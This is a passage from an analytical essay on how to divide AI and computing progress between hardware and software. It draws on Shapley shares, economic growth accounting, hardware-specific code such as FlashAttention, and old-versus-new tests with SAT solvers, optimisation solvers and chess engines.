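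The Shapley method is the only one that meets four conditions. The contributions must add up to the total, they must not depend on the order of the factors, a factor that never changes the outcome must get zero, and the contributions must be linear in the outcome. These conditions are reasonable, but meeting them doesn't show that software caused half of the interaction. Averaging is a convention for dividing the interaction, which has no true split.

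In the laptop example, new software alone gave a 1.5-fold improvement, new hardware alone gave a 4-fold improvement, and both together gave a 60-fold improvement. Software's share is 10% if we count it first and 66% if we count it last. The Shapley share of 38% is a fair compromise, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from combining the two.

The result can also depend on how many factors we count. Suppose an improvement needs more compute, more data and a new algorithm, and none of them helps without the other two. If we divide the credit equally among these three factors, software gets two thirds because it includes both data and algorithms. If we count only hardware and software as factors, software gets half.

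Shapley shares also depend on the endpoints. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that algorithms accounted for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to ResNeXt-101, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms accounted for 33% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2018 Transformer. The share falls to 25% if the comparison ends with GPT-2 and 19% if it ends with GPT-3. Ho and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that companies had started to increase compute much faster. The fall does not mean that software progress slowed, because their fitted curve assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate.

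### How economists met the same problem

Growth accounting divides a country's economic growth between its inputs, usually capital and labour, and everything else. Robert Solow put the method on a firm footing in 1957, starting from

Q = A·F(K, L)

where Q is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology and anything else that raises output from the same inputs. The growth rate of Q is then the growth rates of K and L, each weighted by its marginal effect in percentage terms, plus the growth rate of A. If competition makes firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output, an input's weight equals its share of national income. For example, if capital earns a third of national income and grows by 3% a year, it accounts for one percentage point of growth.

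Solow calculated A as the remainder, much as AI Impacts suggested doing with software. The economist Moses Abramovitz called this remainder "a measure of our ignorance" because it also includes errors and omissions.

Putting A in front of F assumes that better technology raises output by the same proportion at every combination of capital and labour. Hulten points out that this is a strong assumption. We make the same assumption when we treat a software gain as the same at every scale. It fails in the 10,000-fold example, where the gain rises from 4 to 40.

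When the assumption fails, the answer can depend on the route between the two endpoints. *Growth Accounting* (Hulten, 2009) therefore describes estimates based on marginal effects as "local" to the path that the economy actually followed. In the 10,000-fold example, two histories with the same starting and final systems give different results. If everyone switched software when compute had risen tenfold, the switch contributed a factor of about 7, or 15% of the total gain. If they switched when compute had risen 1,000-fold, it contributed a factor of 22, or 24%.

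Suppose that a laboratory adopts the new software at C₀, which multiplies its effective compute by 4, and then increases its physical compute 10,000-fold, which multiplies its effective compute by another 100,000. It then goes back to the old software, losing a factor of 40, and cuts its physical compute to the original level, losing a factor of 10,000. The laboratory is back where it started. But if we multiply the contributions from each step, hardware appears to have increased effective compute tenfold and software to have reduced it tenfold. Repeating the cycle would make both errors larger.

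Statisticians partly address the problem of long distances by updating the weights often and linking the short comparisons into a chain. The United States switched its national accounts from fixed weights to a chained index in 1996. Oulton (2022), in *The Divisia approach to measuring output and productivity*, argues that the ideal index has weights that change continuously, and that annual chains approximate it well. For AI, this would mean measuring the effect of extra compute on each generation of software instead of relying on one old program. Chaining deals with curvature, but even the continuous index generally depends on the path, so it doesn't settle how to divide the effect of an interaction between hardware and software.

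Another remedy is to average the weights at the start and the end. In the 10,000-fold example, a 1% increase in compute raises effective compute by 1% under the old software and about 1.25% under the new. With the average weight of 1.125, compute contributes a factor of 10,000^1.125, or about 31,600. The geometric mean of software's two gains is √(4 × 40), or about 12.6. The product is 400,000, which restores the missing factor of 10, and software's share is 20%, the same as under the Shapley method. Economists use a similar method to compare two countries, estimating how much each could produce with the other's technology and taking the geometric mean of the results.

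This works perfectly because the example has no terms above second order. More complicated functions leave an error, which can grow with distance. Oulton cites Robert Hill's work on a family of indices that are all equally good to second order. On US data, the estimated growth rates were quite sensitive to which index Hill used, at least when he compared pairs of years directly instead of through a chain.

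Growth accounting also shows that a factor's share of growth in one period can be a poor predictor of its share in the next, even when the first period covers 25 years. In figures Hulten collected for US private business, productivity accounted for 64% of growth in output per person from 1948 to 1973, but only 17% from 1979 to 1990.

A correct split also doesn't show what caused the inputs to grow. US output grew by 4.15% a year between 1948 and 1966, and under the standard method, productivity accounted for 34% of this. But better technology also raises incomes, and people invest part of that extra income in more capital. When Hulten counted the growth from this extra capital as part of technology's contribution, technology's share rose to 64%. Both figures are valid. The first measures how much more the economy could produce from given inputs, and the second measures how much of the growth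 would not have happened without the new technology.

Some economists go further. *Technology and Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports Richard Nelson's view that dividing the credit between technology, skills and equipment "makes little sense" if each makes the others more valuable. This seems too strong for short distances, where the interaction is small, but it is a fair objection to a single percentage for several decades. Decades after his remark about ignorance, Abramovitz still thought, in *Search for the Sources of Growth*, that too little was known about how capital and technology affect each other.

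### The choice of measure

Whether there is an interaction depends on how one measures performance. Suppose a program's speed is H × S and both factors double from 1 to 2, so speed rises from 1 to 4. Either change alone would have added 1, so the remaining 1 of the total increase of 3 is an interaction. On a logarithmic scale, each change contributes one doubling and there is no interaction.

So the same history can give different shares on different scales, even with the same method. The next table measures the 10,000-fold example in four ways. For the rating, assume that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 200 points up to 10,000·C₀ and 100 points after that. For the exams, assume that a system with effective compute E answers a fraction E/(E + M) of the questions correctly, where M is 1,000·C₀ for the easy exam and 100,000·C₀ for the hard one.

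| Measure | Software counted first | Software counted last | Shapley average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of effective compute | 11% | 29% | 20% |
| Rating points | 13% | 17% | 15% |
| Points on the easy exam | 0.3% | 9% | 5% |
| Points on the hard exam | 0% | 89% | 44% |

On the easy exam, extra compute alone raises the score from almost zero to 91%, which leaves little for software to add. On the hard exam, extra compute alone raises the score to only 9%, and the new software then raises it to 80%. But the new software alone would barely have raised the score on either exam. Reaching 80% on the hard exam required both compute and software, which the Shapley average of 44% doesn't show.

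The choice of measure also matters in real estimates. In an extrapolation by Ho and colleagues, algorithms account for 42% of the doublings in effective compute from 2014 to 2023. Their Shapley calculation instead used perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. On that measure, algorithms contributed between 5% and 40%, depending on the pair of models. The two calculations don't cover exactly the same years, but compute accounts for more than half in both.

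The choice of accuracy threshold also affects the estimated pace of software progress, mostly when the threshold is very high. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed to classify images halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, every 5.4 months at 84%, and about every three weeks at 88%.

Their shares were much less sensitive to the scale. When they repeated the Shapley calculation with log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) instead of accuracy, the share credited to algorithms changed by less than two percentage points for every pair of models. But the accuracies ranged only from about 63% to 91%, and the two scales differ most near 0% and 100%. A forecast that extends from systems that fail nearly every question to systems that answer nearly all of them correctly would cross both of those regions.

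## Why software is tied to the hardware it was designed for

To work out how much of an improvement comes from combining hardware and software, one needs to know how old software performs on new hardware and how new software performs on old hardware. Records of such tests are rare, because people mostly run programs on the kind of machine they were designed for. On other machines, a program may run at a fraction of the possible speed, or not at all. Some of these problems take a day to fix, while others require a different algorithm.

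### Memory, processors, precision and communication

The simplest obstacle is memory. The language model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which take up 671 GB at one byte each. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has about 86 GB of memory, so storing the parameters alone takes eight of them. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) write in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that language models' memory needs grow by more than 1,000% a year, while the capacity of fast memory typically grows by less than 50%.

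A machine with too little memory for a model can still run it by reading parameters from disk as needed. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of one). Suppose an old laptop reads 100 MB a second from its disk and does 10 billion operations a second. Reading those parameters, at one byte each, takes about six minutes per token, while the arithmetic, at two operations per parameter, takes about seven seconds. An estimate based only on the laptop's operations per second would make it seem about fifty times faster than it is.

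The number of processors matters too, though for decades most programmers could ignore it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) describes how IBM's System/360 mainframes shared a set of instructions, so the same program could run on machines of different power. Physical limits later slowed improvements in single processors, so manufacturers put several cores on each chip instead. A program that does one thing at a time, like the old video editor in the laptop example, uses less than 2% of the capacity of a 64-core machine.

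Rewriting most of the program helps less than one might expect. If a share p of the work can be divided among n cores, the program runs faster by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/n)

Amdahl's law limits how much a program can gain from extra cores. If 90% of a program's work can run in parallel, 64 cores make it 8.8 times faster than one core, and a thousand cores make it only 9.9 times faster. So if we run one old program on machines from 1985 and 2000, the newer machine will probably be much faster. The same test with machines from 2005 and 2020 may show much less improvement, even if total computing power grew by the same factor, because more of the later growth came from adding cores.

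Chips also do arithmetic faster when each number has fewer digits. An H100 multiplies matrices twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a program written for 16-bit numbers leaves half of that speed unused. Conversely, *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that the gains from one popular 8-bit program are unavailable on Nvidia's previous generation of chips and older ones.

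DeepSeek's engineers invented a number format that spaces numbers logarithmically. In tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, training was more accurate with it than with the standard 8-bit formats. But they dropped it because their chips were slow at converting numbers into and out of the format, which could have added 50% to 100% in overhead.

The speed of communication between chips can shape a model's design. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with links slowed to comply with regulations. Links between servers were about four times slower than links within a server. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to eight of 256 specialised parts, which could be on eight different servers. The engineers limited each token to four servers, which halves the traffic between servers in the worst case. With faster links, they would have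 had less reason to do this.

Designing the model and the machine to suit each other in this way is called hardware–software co-design. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) compared 1,942 model designs and found that different hardware limits lead to qualitatively different best designs, especially in how much of a mixture-of-experts model should be active at once. The best software for two machines can therefore differ in design, not only in speed.

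### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network reads text in order. At each position t, it calculates a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

where x_t is the word at that position. The network needs the 999th hidden state before it can calculate the 1,000th, so a text of 1,000 words takes 1,000 successive steps however many processors are available. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that the same is true when the training program works backwards through the text to adjust the network. A graphics processor, or GPU, has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time, and a recurrent network leaves many of them waiting. Processing several texts together keeps more of them busy, but each extra text takes up memory.

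*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer partly to solve this problem. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that recurrence "precludes parallelization within training examples", which matters most for long texts, because memory then limits how many a GPU can process together. A transformer instead uses attention, which compares every word directly with every other. The whole text is available during training, so the GPU can make all the comparisons at once. Of the two common forms of attention, Vaswani and colleagues chose the one that could use existing, highly optimised code for multiplying matrices.

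Whether a recurrent layer or an attention layer is the better software depends on the machine. For a text of n words and a network of width d, a recurrent layer needs about n·d² operations in n successive steps. An attention layer needs about n²·d operations, but the number of successive steps stays constant as the text gets longer. With a width of 512 and a text of 4,096 words, attention needs eight times as much arithmetic, ignoring constant factors. The recurrent layer should therefore be faster on a machine that does one operation at a time, and the attention layer should be much faster on a GPU with enough processing units working in parallel.

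Hardware explains only part of the transformer's success. Attention also connects distant words directly, which makes relationships between them easier to learn. On a test of English-to-German translation, the large transformer scored 28.4, while a recurrent system from Google scored 24.6 with the same estimated training compute. Vaswani and colleagues estimated compute by multiplying the training time by the number of chips and their typical speed, which counts a chip's idle time as compute. The transformer's higher score could therefore come from better learning, better use of the machine, or both. But later experiments that count only the necessary operations also find transformers more efficient than LSTMs.

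*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) partly avoids this waiting by treating the L steps of a recurrent network as a system of L equations. The program guesses all the hidden states at once, then improves the guesses with Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces the equations with linear approximations. A GPU can solve each set of linear equations in about log₂ L stages, or 10 for a text of 1,024 words. Three rounds of improvement were enough in the paper's tests, so about 30 successive stages replaced 1,024 steps.

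This method ran recurrent networks up to 665 times faster than computing them step by step. Danieli and colleagues used it to train networks with 7 billion parameters that predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size. But the method does extra arithmetic, and an ordinary LSTM, which dates from 1997, would require far too much of it, so they first had to simplify the LSTM's internal connections. The number of rounds can also be a problem. *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes a task on which Newton's method needed one round, while three related methods needed nearly as many rounds as there were steps. Making an LSTM practical on modern GPUs therefore took a 2025 algorithm and changes to the LSTM itself, which is not quite the same as running the old software on new hardware.

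### FlashAttention and code for one generation of chips

Transformers suit GPUs in general, but still need code that suits the particular chip. Attention gives each pair of words a score, so N words produce an N × N table of scores. A function called softmax then turns each word's scores into weights that add up to 1. The standard program writes the whole table to the GPU's main memory and reads it back, which often takes longer than the arithmetic.

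*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoided storing the table. Each group of processors on Nvidia's A100 GPU has a small memory beside it that is about ten times as fast as the GPU's main memory. FlashAttention divides the table into blocks that fit in this faster memory and finishes with each block before loading the next.

The difficulty is that softmax divides by a sum over a whole row of the table, and the program sees only part of the row at a time. FlashAttention therefore keeps track of the largest score so far, m, and a running sum ℓ of e^(score − m). If two blocks have maxima m₁ and m₂ and sums ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, the sum for both together is

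ℓ = e^(m₁−m)·ℓ₁ + e^(m₂−m)·ℓ₂

where m is the larger of the two maxima. The program rescales its partial results in the same way, and the final result is mathematically identical to that of standard attention.

In a test with a version of GPT-2 on an A100, FlashAttention cut memory traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The number of arithmetic operations rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, because the program recalculates some values instead of storing them. FlashAttention was therefore 5.7 times faster but used 13% more compute. If we measure software progress by the number of operations needed, it looks slightly worse than the software it improved on.

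FlashAttention has needed a redesign for each new generation of chips. The second version used only 35% of the H100's theoretical speed, while good code for multiplying matrices uses 80% to 90%. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi et al., 2024) attributes part of the gap to outdated instructions, which are fairly easy to replace. More fundamentally, the old algorithm did its steps one at a time, while the H100 can move data, multiply matrices and calculate exponentials simultaneously. The third version overlaps these steps and reaches 75%.

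On the next generation of chips, Blackwell, calculating the exponentials in softmax became a bottleneck. According to *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026), the B200, a Blackwell chip, multiplies matrices 2.25 times as fast as the H100, but each of its processors calculates exponentials no faster per clock cycle. Zadouri and colleagues redesigned the program to calculate some exponentials with polynomials on other parts of the chip, and it reaches 71% of the theoretical speed. Some of the H100's matrix instructions don't work on the B200, so parts of the older code could not run there without changes.

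A program may not suit every chip even within one generation. *MpFA* (2026) found that attention code written for Blackwell's consumer chips can't fully exploit the data-centre chips in the same generation. Newer Blackwell chips calculate exponentials twice as fast as the B200, which makes the polynomial method less useful.

The B200 has slightly more processors than the H100 and a slightly faster clock, so it can calculate about 13% more exponentials per second. The hardware therefore improved by a factor of 2.25 for one operation but only 1.13 for exponentials, and we can't say how much it improved overall without knowing which software will run on it. AI Impacts had worried that hardware might not be measurable enough for its simple picture to work, and this is an example of that problem.

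### The hardware lottery

Over decades, the available machines also affect which software exists. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than other ideas.

Neural networks are the main example. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard method for training them, in 1963, and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 they had combined it with convolutional networks, a design that later worked very well on images. Yet deep networks, which have many layers, did not become widely accepted until the 2010s.

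Hooker blames much of the delay on ordinary processors (CPUs), which handle instructions in sequence and fetch data through a narrow channel. Neural networks mostly multiply large matrices, and this used up the channel's capacity before researchers could train networks with many layers. People built specialised AI machines in the 1980s, but several, including the Connection Machine and those of Japan's Fifth Generation project, were better suited to programs based on logical rules, then the dominant approach to AI.

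In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs, which are chips made for video games.

Someone who measured how much deep networks improved performance on 1990 hardware would have found little or no benefit, and might have concluded that this software contributed almost nothing to progress. By 2012, the same ideas improved performance a great deal. The 1990 measurement would have been accurate at the time but useless for forecasting the next 25 years.

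Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to prove that hardware caused the delay. Nobody can rerun history with different machines, and datasets and training methods also improved over those decades. Even if hardware was the cause, the losing ideas were not necessarily better. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) makes this point about transformers, whose fit with GPUs brought more investment and better tools, which made them more attractive to researchers. Some of their dominance may therefore reflect convenience, but this doesn't show that another design would have beaten them.

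The hardware lottery creates a selection problem for anyone dividing past progress between hardware and software, because the historical record consists mostly of software that suited the machines of its time. Ideas that needed other machines are missing or look worse than they were. Hooker's more recent example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on chips specialised for multiplying matrices.

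Chip designers also adapt their chips to the software techniques that succeed. Zhao and colleagues had trouble with 8-bit training because their chips could not efficiently apply separate scaling factors to small groups of numbers, which Blackwell chips now do in hardware. Today's chips and programs have therefore adapted to each other over many generations. When we run a much older program on a current chip, we lose the benefit of that adaptation, so the chip looks less valuable than it is to current software.

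### Settings that depend on the size of the model

Better hardware usually means larger models, and methods that work at one size can fail or be pointless at another. For example, an attention score in the transformer paper is a sum of d_k products, where d_k is the number of values that represent a word in each comparison. If the values are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √d_k, which is 2 when d_k is 4 and 8 when d_k is 64.

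Softmax raises e to the power of each score. A word whose score is one standard deviation above average gets about 7 times the weight of an average word when d_k is 4, but about 3,000 times the weight when d_k is 64. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such lopsided weights make it hard for the network to learn, so they divided every score by √d_k, which keeps the standard deviation at 1. Without this correction, their type of attention did about as well as the main alternative when d_k was small and worse when it was large. Someone who tested the correction only on small networks would have seen little reason to use it.

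DeepSeek's engineers had a similar problem with 8-bit arithmetic. Their chips keep only a limited number of digits when adding up the products, which can make training large models unstable. Some of their other methods are pointless for small models. For example, sending each token to at most four servers does nothing for a model that fits on a single server.

But settings often carry over to new model sizes better than these examples suggest. Vaswani and colleagues made the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment in training, proportional to 1/√width, so a network 16 times as wide gets a quarter of the learning rate. Zhao and colleagues tested each new method extensively on small models, made minimal adjustments at large scale, and did a single full training run. Their 8-bit method reduced accuracy by less than 0.25% in models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters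 before they used it on the full model, which has 671 billion. This approach would not work if methods routinely failed at new sizes.

It is weaker evidence about long distances, because the largest of those test models was already about a third of the final size and the engineers chose methods that they expected to carry over. A training recipe from 2012 is a harder case, because its designers had no plans for models thousands of times larger.

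### What retuning can and cannot repair

In *GPU Performance Portability Needs Autotuning*, Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica (2025) measured how much speed a program can lose when only its settings are chosen for a different chip. They wrote one attention program for two GPUs, Nvidia's A100 and AMD's MI250, with adjustable settings such as block size. With the best settings for the AMD chip, the program ran on the Nvidia chip at as little as 7% of the speed it reached with the best settings for the Nvidia chip. Some settings for one chip were invalid on the other.

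They then let a computer search for better settings, for up to 24 hours on each chip, without changing the program. The tuned program ran at between 78% and 230% of the speed of code that experts had written for each chip. So a day of automatic tuning can eliminate a large loss of speed, about fourteenfold in the worst case. But the two GPUs use similar manufacturing technology, so the experiment tested a change of manufacturer, not decades of progress.

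Repairs that involve rewriting code take longer. Ringlein and colleagues report that adapting the FlashAttention library to the H100's generation took more than a year, and that programmers had to change over 40% of its code for the AMD chip. AI is speeding up such work. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent work on attention code for the B200 for seven days. It produced 40 successive versions, the best of which was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. The agent then adapted the code to another type of attention in 30 minutes. It could consult FlashAttention-4's source code, so this result doesn't show how quickly it could have modernised a much older program.

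A mismatch between software and hardware is repairable if recompiling the program or changing its settings lets it do the same calculation well, and basic if the algorithm or the model itself has to change. For example, retuning cannot make a recurrent network calculate its 1,000th hidden state before its 999th, or fit 671 GB of parameters into 86 GB of memory. FlashAttention, which most people would call better software, is a borderline case because it gives the same mathematical result as the standard program but needed a new algorithm.

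"The same software on better hardware" can mean the unchanged program, the program with new settings, or the same mathematical function with the best code for the new machine. Which meaning we choose makes a large difference even over one generation of chips. On the H100, FlashAttention-2 performs about 350 trillion operations a second, and FlashAttention-3 performs up to 740 trillion. This factor of 2.1 counts as software progress if we hold the program fixed, but as hardware progress if we hold only the mathematical function fixed. The speedup required both features that older chips lack and skilled programmers to use them.

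Neither choice is wrong, but we should state how much rewriting an estimate allows, and allow the same amount in both directions. If we retune old software for a new machine but don't retune new software for an old one, we will overstate the contribution of hardware.

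## Tests that run old software on new hardware and the reverse

Instead of extrapolating from small changes, one can run old and new software on both old and new machines. This gives four results:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | Starting point | Shows the effect of hardware alone |
| New software | Shows the effect of software alone | Shows the whole improvement |

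Someone who uses AI Impacts' shortcut predicts the top right result from a small change in hardware instead of measuring it. Measuring it shows how wrong the prediction was. Subtracting the two separate effects from the total improvement also shows how large the interaction is, but not how to divide it between hardware and software.

A fair test needs matching conditions. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a good version of this test in chess and listed what to control. Programs should get similar amounts of time per move, and those run on the old machine should get no more memory than it had. Some modern programs look up endgame positions in tables that took large computers to produce. These tables would give new software the benefit of new hardware even on an old machine, so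 Christiano wanted to exclude them, or at least measure their effect.

Today's best program may be a poor choice for the old machine because it is tuned for modern hardware. Christiano suggested using whichever modern program works best on very small computers. The machines should also be of similar standing in their own time, since comparing an expensive old computer with a cheap new one would understate hardware progress.

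### Logic solvers on a computer from 1999

The most complete test of this kind used SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or C)" is true if A and C are true. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* calls these solvers primary tools for hard computational problems.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, took three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. They ran all six on a Pentium III computer from 1999 and on a server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average share of problems solved.

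| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 26% | 40% |
| New solvers | 47% | 96% |

New hardware alone added 14 percentage points and new software alone added 21, but both together added 69. About half of the improvement therefore appeared only when new solvers ran on the new machine. Software's share is 30% if we add the new software before the new hardware, and 80% if we add it after.

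The size of the interaction depends on how we combine the solvers. If we could pick the best of the three solvers for each problem, the old solvers would solve 87 problems on the old machine and 124 on the new one, while the new solvers would solve 124 and 198. Hardware alone adds 37 problems, software alone adds 37, and combining them adds 37 more than the sum of those two gains. The interaction's share of the total gain falls from a half to a third, which is still too large to ignore.

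The percentage of problems solved is capped at 100%, which might distort the comparison. But converting the table's averages to log-odds, which have no cap, raises the interaction's share to 63%.

Individual solvers responded very differently to the new machine. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old machine and 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. Someone who tested only Grasp would conclude that twenty years of hardware progress had hardly any effect. MapleSat19 solved more problems than any other solver on the new machine (195), but the fewest of the three modern solvers on the old one (77). Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for this, but suspected that MapleSat19's data structures and strong tuning for modern hardware contributed.

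Several of the researchers' choices favoured either hardware or software. They left out solvers that use many processor cores at once, so the test misses much of what hardware gained after 2005. They ran the old solvers with modern compilers and operating systems, which may have helped the old software. They also deliberately chose problems of medium difficulty, because the modern solver Glucose finished almost every problem in an older collection in less than a second, while many newer problems were too big to run on the old machine.

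They also decided not to invite other people to enter solvers, because developers would probably retune modern solvers for the old machine while nobody retuned the old solvers. This would have made software's contribution look larger.

### Planning problems that old software never solves

For some programs, twenty years is about the limit of such tests. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared solvers for linear and mixed integer programming, the planning problems that Bixby had used. The old versions failed on one of the researchers' newer systems. Current versions don't run on the 32-bit computers of 2001, so the researchers could not measure new software on an old machine.

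The tests could not cover new solvers on old computers, but they covered the other three combinations. An old solver ran about 20 times faster on a modern desktop computer than on a Pentium III, although in one set of tests the factor ranged from 16 to almost 47. On the modern computer, the best solvers of 2020 were about 9 times faster than the best of around 2001 at linear programming, and about 50 times faster at mixed integer programming. Multiplying the hardware and software factors gives total speed-ups of about 180 and 1,000. Software accounts for 42% of the doublings in speed for linear programming and 57% for mixed integer programming.

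These calculations count software last, so the whole interaction between hardware and software is attributed to software. If a new solver is faster because it divides its work among eight cores, the gain counts as software, even though the old machine had only one core.

The averages also combine very different speed-ups. When Koch and colleagues compared an old solver on the Pentium III with a new one on the modern computer, the speed-up on nine selected problems ranged from 33-fold to nearly 44,000-fold.

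A bigger difficulty is that the averages cover only problems that both generations could solve within a day. None of the old solvers could solve 149 of the 240 problems in a standard collection, even with 24 hours on the modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on them.

If we treat an old solver as finishing each of these problems exactly at the time limit, the software gain over the whole collection is 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. If we instead count each failure as 100 times the 24-hour limit, the gain is 8,125-fold. With hardware fixed at 20-fold, changing only how we score failures raises software's share of the total from 55% to 66% to 75%. Koch and colleagues preferred to report the 50-fold speed-up and the number of newly solvable problems separately. This seems right, because we can't calculate a speed-up for a problem that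 the old software never solves.

Faster hardware would have let the old solvers solve few additional problems. Only 14 problems took them between two and 24 hours, so a machine one-twelfth as fast would have solved nearly as many in a day.

New hardware and new software made each other more effective in the SAT test, but in mixed integer programming they may now partly reduce each other's benefits. A solver splits a hard problem into branches, and extra cores let it search more of them at once, but better algorithms leave fewer branches to search. Of 339 problems, the old solvers could finish only two without branching, and the new ones could finish 25, which leaves less work for extra cores. Koch and colleagues thought that hardware and algorithms had worked together better in the past.

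This could change again. They knew of no leading solver that used GPUs in 2020, so their factor of 20 leaves out most of the hardware that AI companies buy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that GPUs have since become more useful for linear programming.

### Chess programs on slower machines

Chess tests cover a longer period and show more clearly how the split changes with distance. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) estimates how well a modern program would have played on old computers. Hippke used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest programs that don't use a neural network.

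Hippke limited the number of positions that Stockfish could examine during a game instead of using old computers. In 10,000 simulated matches, Stockfish played against slower versions of itself and against older programs. Hippke then used old speed tests to work out which machines could have examined that many positions in the time allowed. These compute estimates could be off by about 20%, which hardly matters when the differences are a hundredfold. But the memory stayed the same throughout, which may be unrealistic for very old machines.

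The chess program Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 on a machine from 2019. At 68 million instructions per second, roughly the speed of a 486 desktop processor from 1994, it still reached 2,850, the rating of world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov that year, was a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 special chess chips.

Hippke concluded that modern software was equivalent to roughly a hundredfold increase in compute, or about ten years of hardware progress. The largest gain was between a hundredfold and a thousandfold. The gain was smaller on the slower computers of the 1980s, because a very slow machine can't do much with any algorithm. So the software gain depends on the machine, as it did in the SAT test.

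Programs based on neural networks did worse on slow machines. Leela Chess Zero, which can beat programs like Stockfish 8 on modern hardware, reached a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium. Stockfish 8 needed about half as much compute to play that well. Some old machines could not run the larger networks at all. Testing only Leela Chess Zero would show a smaller gain from modern software on old machines than testing Stockfish, so Christiano wanted the best modern program for each machine.

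### An old chess program on a new machine

Christiano also asked for the opposite test. Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, chose Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s that still works with modern testing tools. In the first attempt, Stockfish 14 won all 1,000 games against Rebel. This shows that Rebel was worse but not by how much, since any large enough rating gap would give the same result.

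Hippke then rented a server and ran another 1,911 games, this time against Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 and won none, which implies a gap of 941 points, give or take 63. Stockfish's rating in these conditions was 3,630, so Rebel's was about 2,689. On a 90 MHz Pentium in the 1990s, Rebel had been rated 2,415.

About 200 times as much compute added only 274 points. The whole gap between Rebel on the old machine and Stockfish on the new one was 1,215 points, so hardware's share was 23% and software's was 77%. Again, this split counts the hardware gain first and the software gain last.

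We can use this result to check the shortcut. A common rule of thumb in computer chess is that each doubling of compute adds about 70 points. A 200-fold increase is 7.6 doublings, so the rule predicts a gain of about 535 points, or 44% of the total. The rule works well for one or two doublings, but over this range the shortcut overestimates hardware's measured contribution by a factor of about two.

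Hippke also tested a shorter period, using Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Good consumer processors became about 8 times faster in those years, and this speedup closed 189 points of the 379-point gap between the two versions. Hardware's share was therefore 50% over eight years, compared with 23% over about 25 years. Hippke concluded that no fixed percentage is a good answer, because each doubling of compute adds less than the one before.

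This is the most direct evidence that the split changes with distance, but the size of the change is uncertain. Stockfish's developers rate new versions by playing them against old ones, and on their scale hardware closed only 30% of the 631-point gap. But Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute, or five doublings, to match Stockfish 13. An 8-fold increase is three doublings, so it should have closed more than 60% of the gap if early doublings add the most. Hardware's short-distance share could plausibly be anywhere between these two estimates, and that whole range is above 23%. The two tests also used different programs, and Rebel may simply make worse use of modern machines than Stockfish 3 does.

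### Two answers about the 1995 championship

People drew opposite conclusions from these results. In an online discussion of AI forecasts in December 2021, Carl Shulman, whose conversation with Christiano had prompted the chess tests, argued that hardware tends to account for more of the improvement than software on a logarithmic scale. Another commenter doubted this, and asked whether the search methods of old chess programs could match AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, with any reasonable amount of extra compute, and whether a chatbot like Eliza, which followed simple scripts in the 1960s, could match GPT-3.

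Christiano used Hippke's data to show that the relative contributions of hardware and software depend on the level of performance. Fritz won the world computer chess championship in 1995. Christiano estimated that a team could have won while spending about 50 times less on compute with modern software, or far more than 1,000 times less with modern hardware. By this measure, hardware progress was several times as important as software progress.

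But if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015, software is much more important, because "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance". In the Rebel test, the old program did not win a single game, even with 200 times as much compute.

Both answers are correct. The first shows how much easier each kind of progress made an old achievement, and the second shows what it took to reach a new one. The first is therefore relevant to whether someone could have built a champion chess program earlier, and the second to whether we could have today's systems without new software.

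One reply suggested a rough formula for the pattern, ignoring all constants:

rating = ln(ln C) + t

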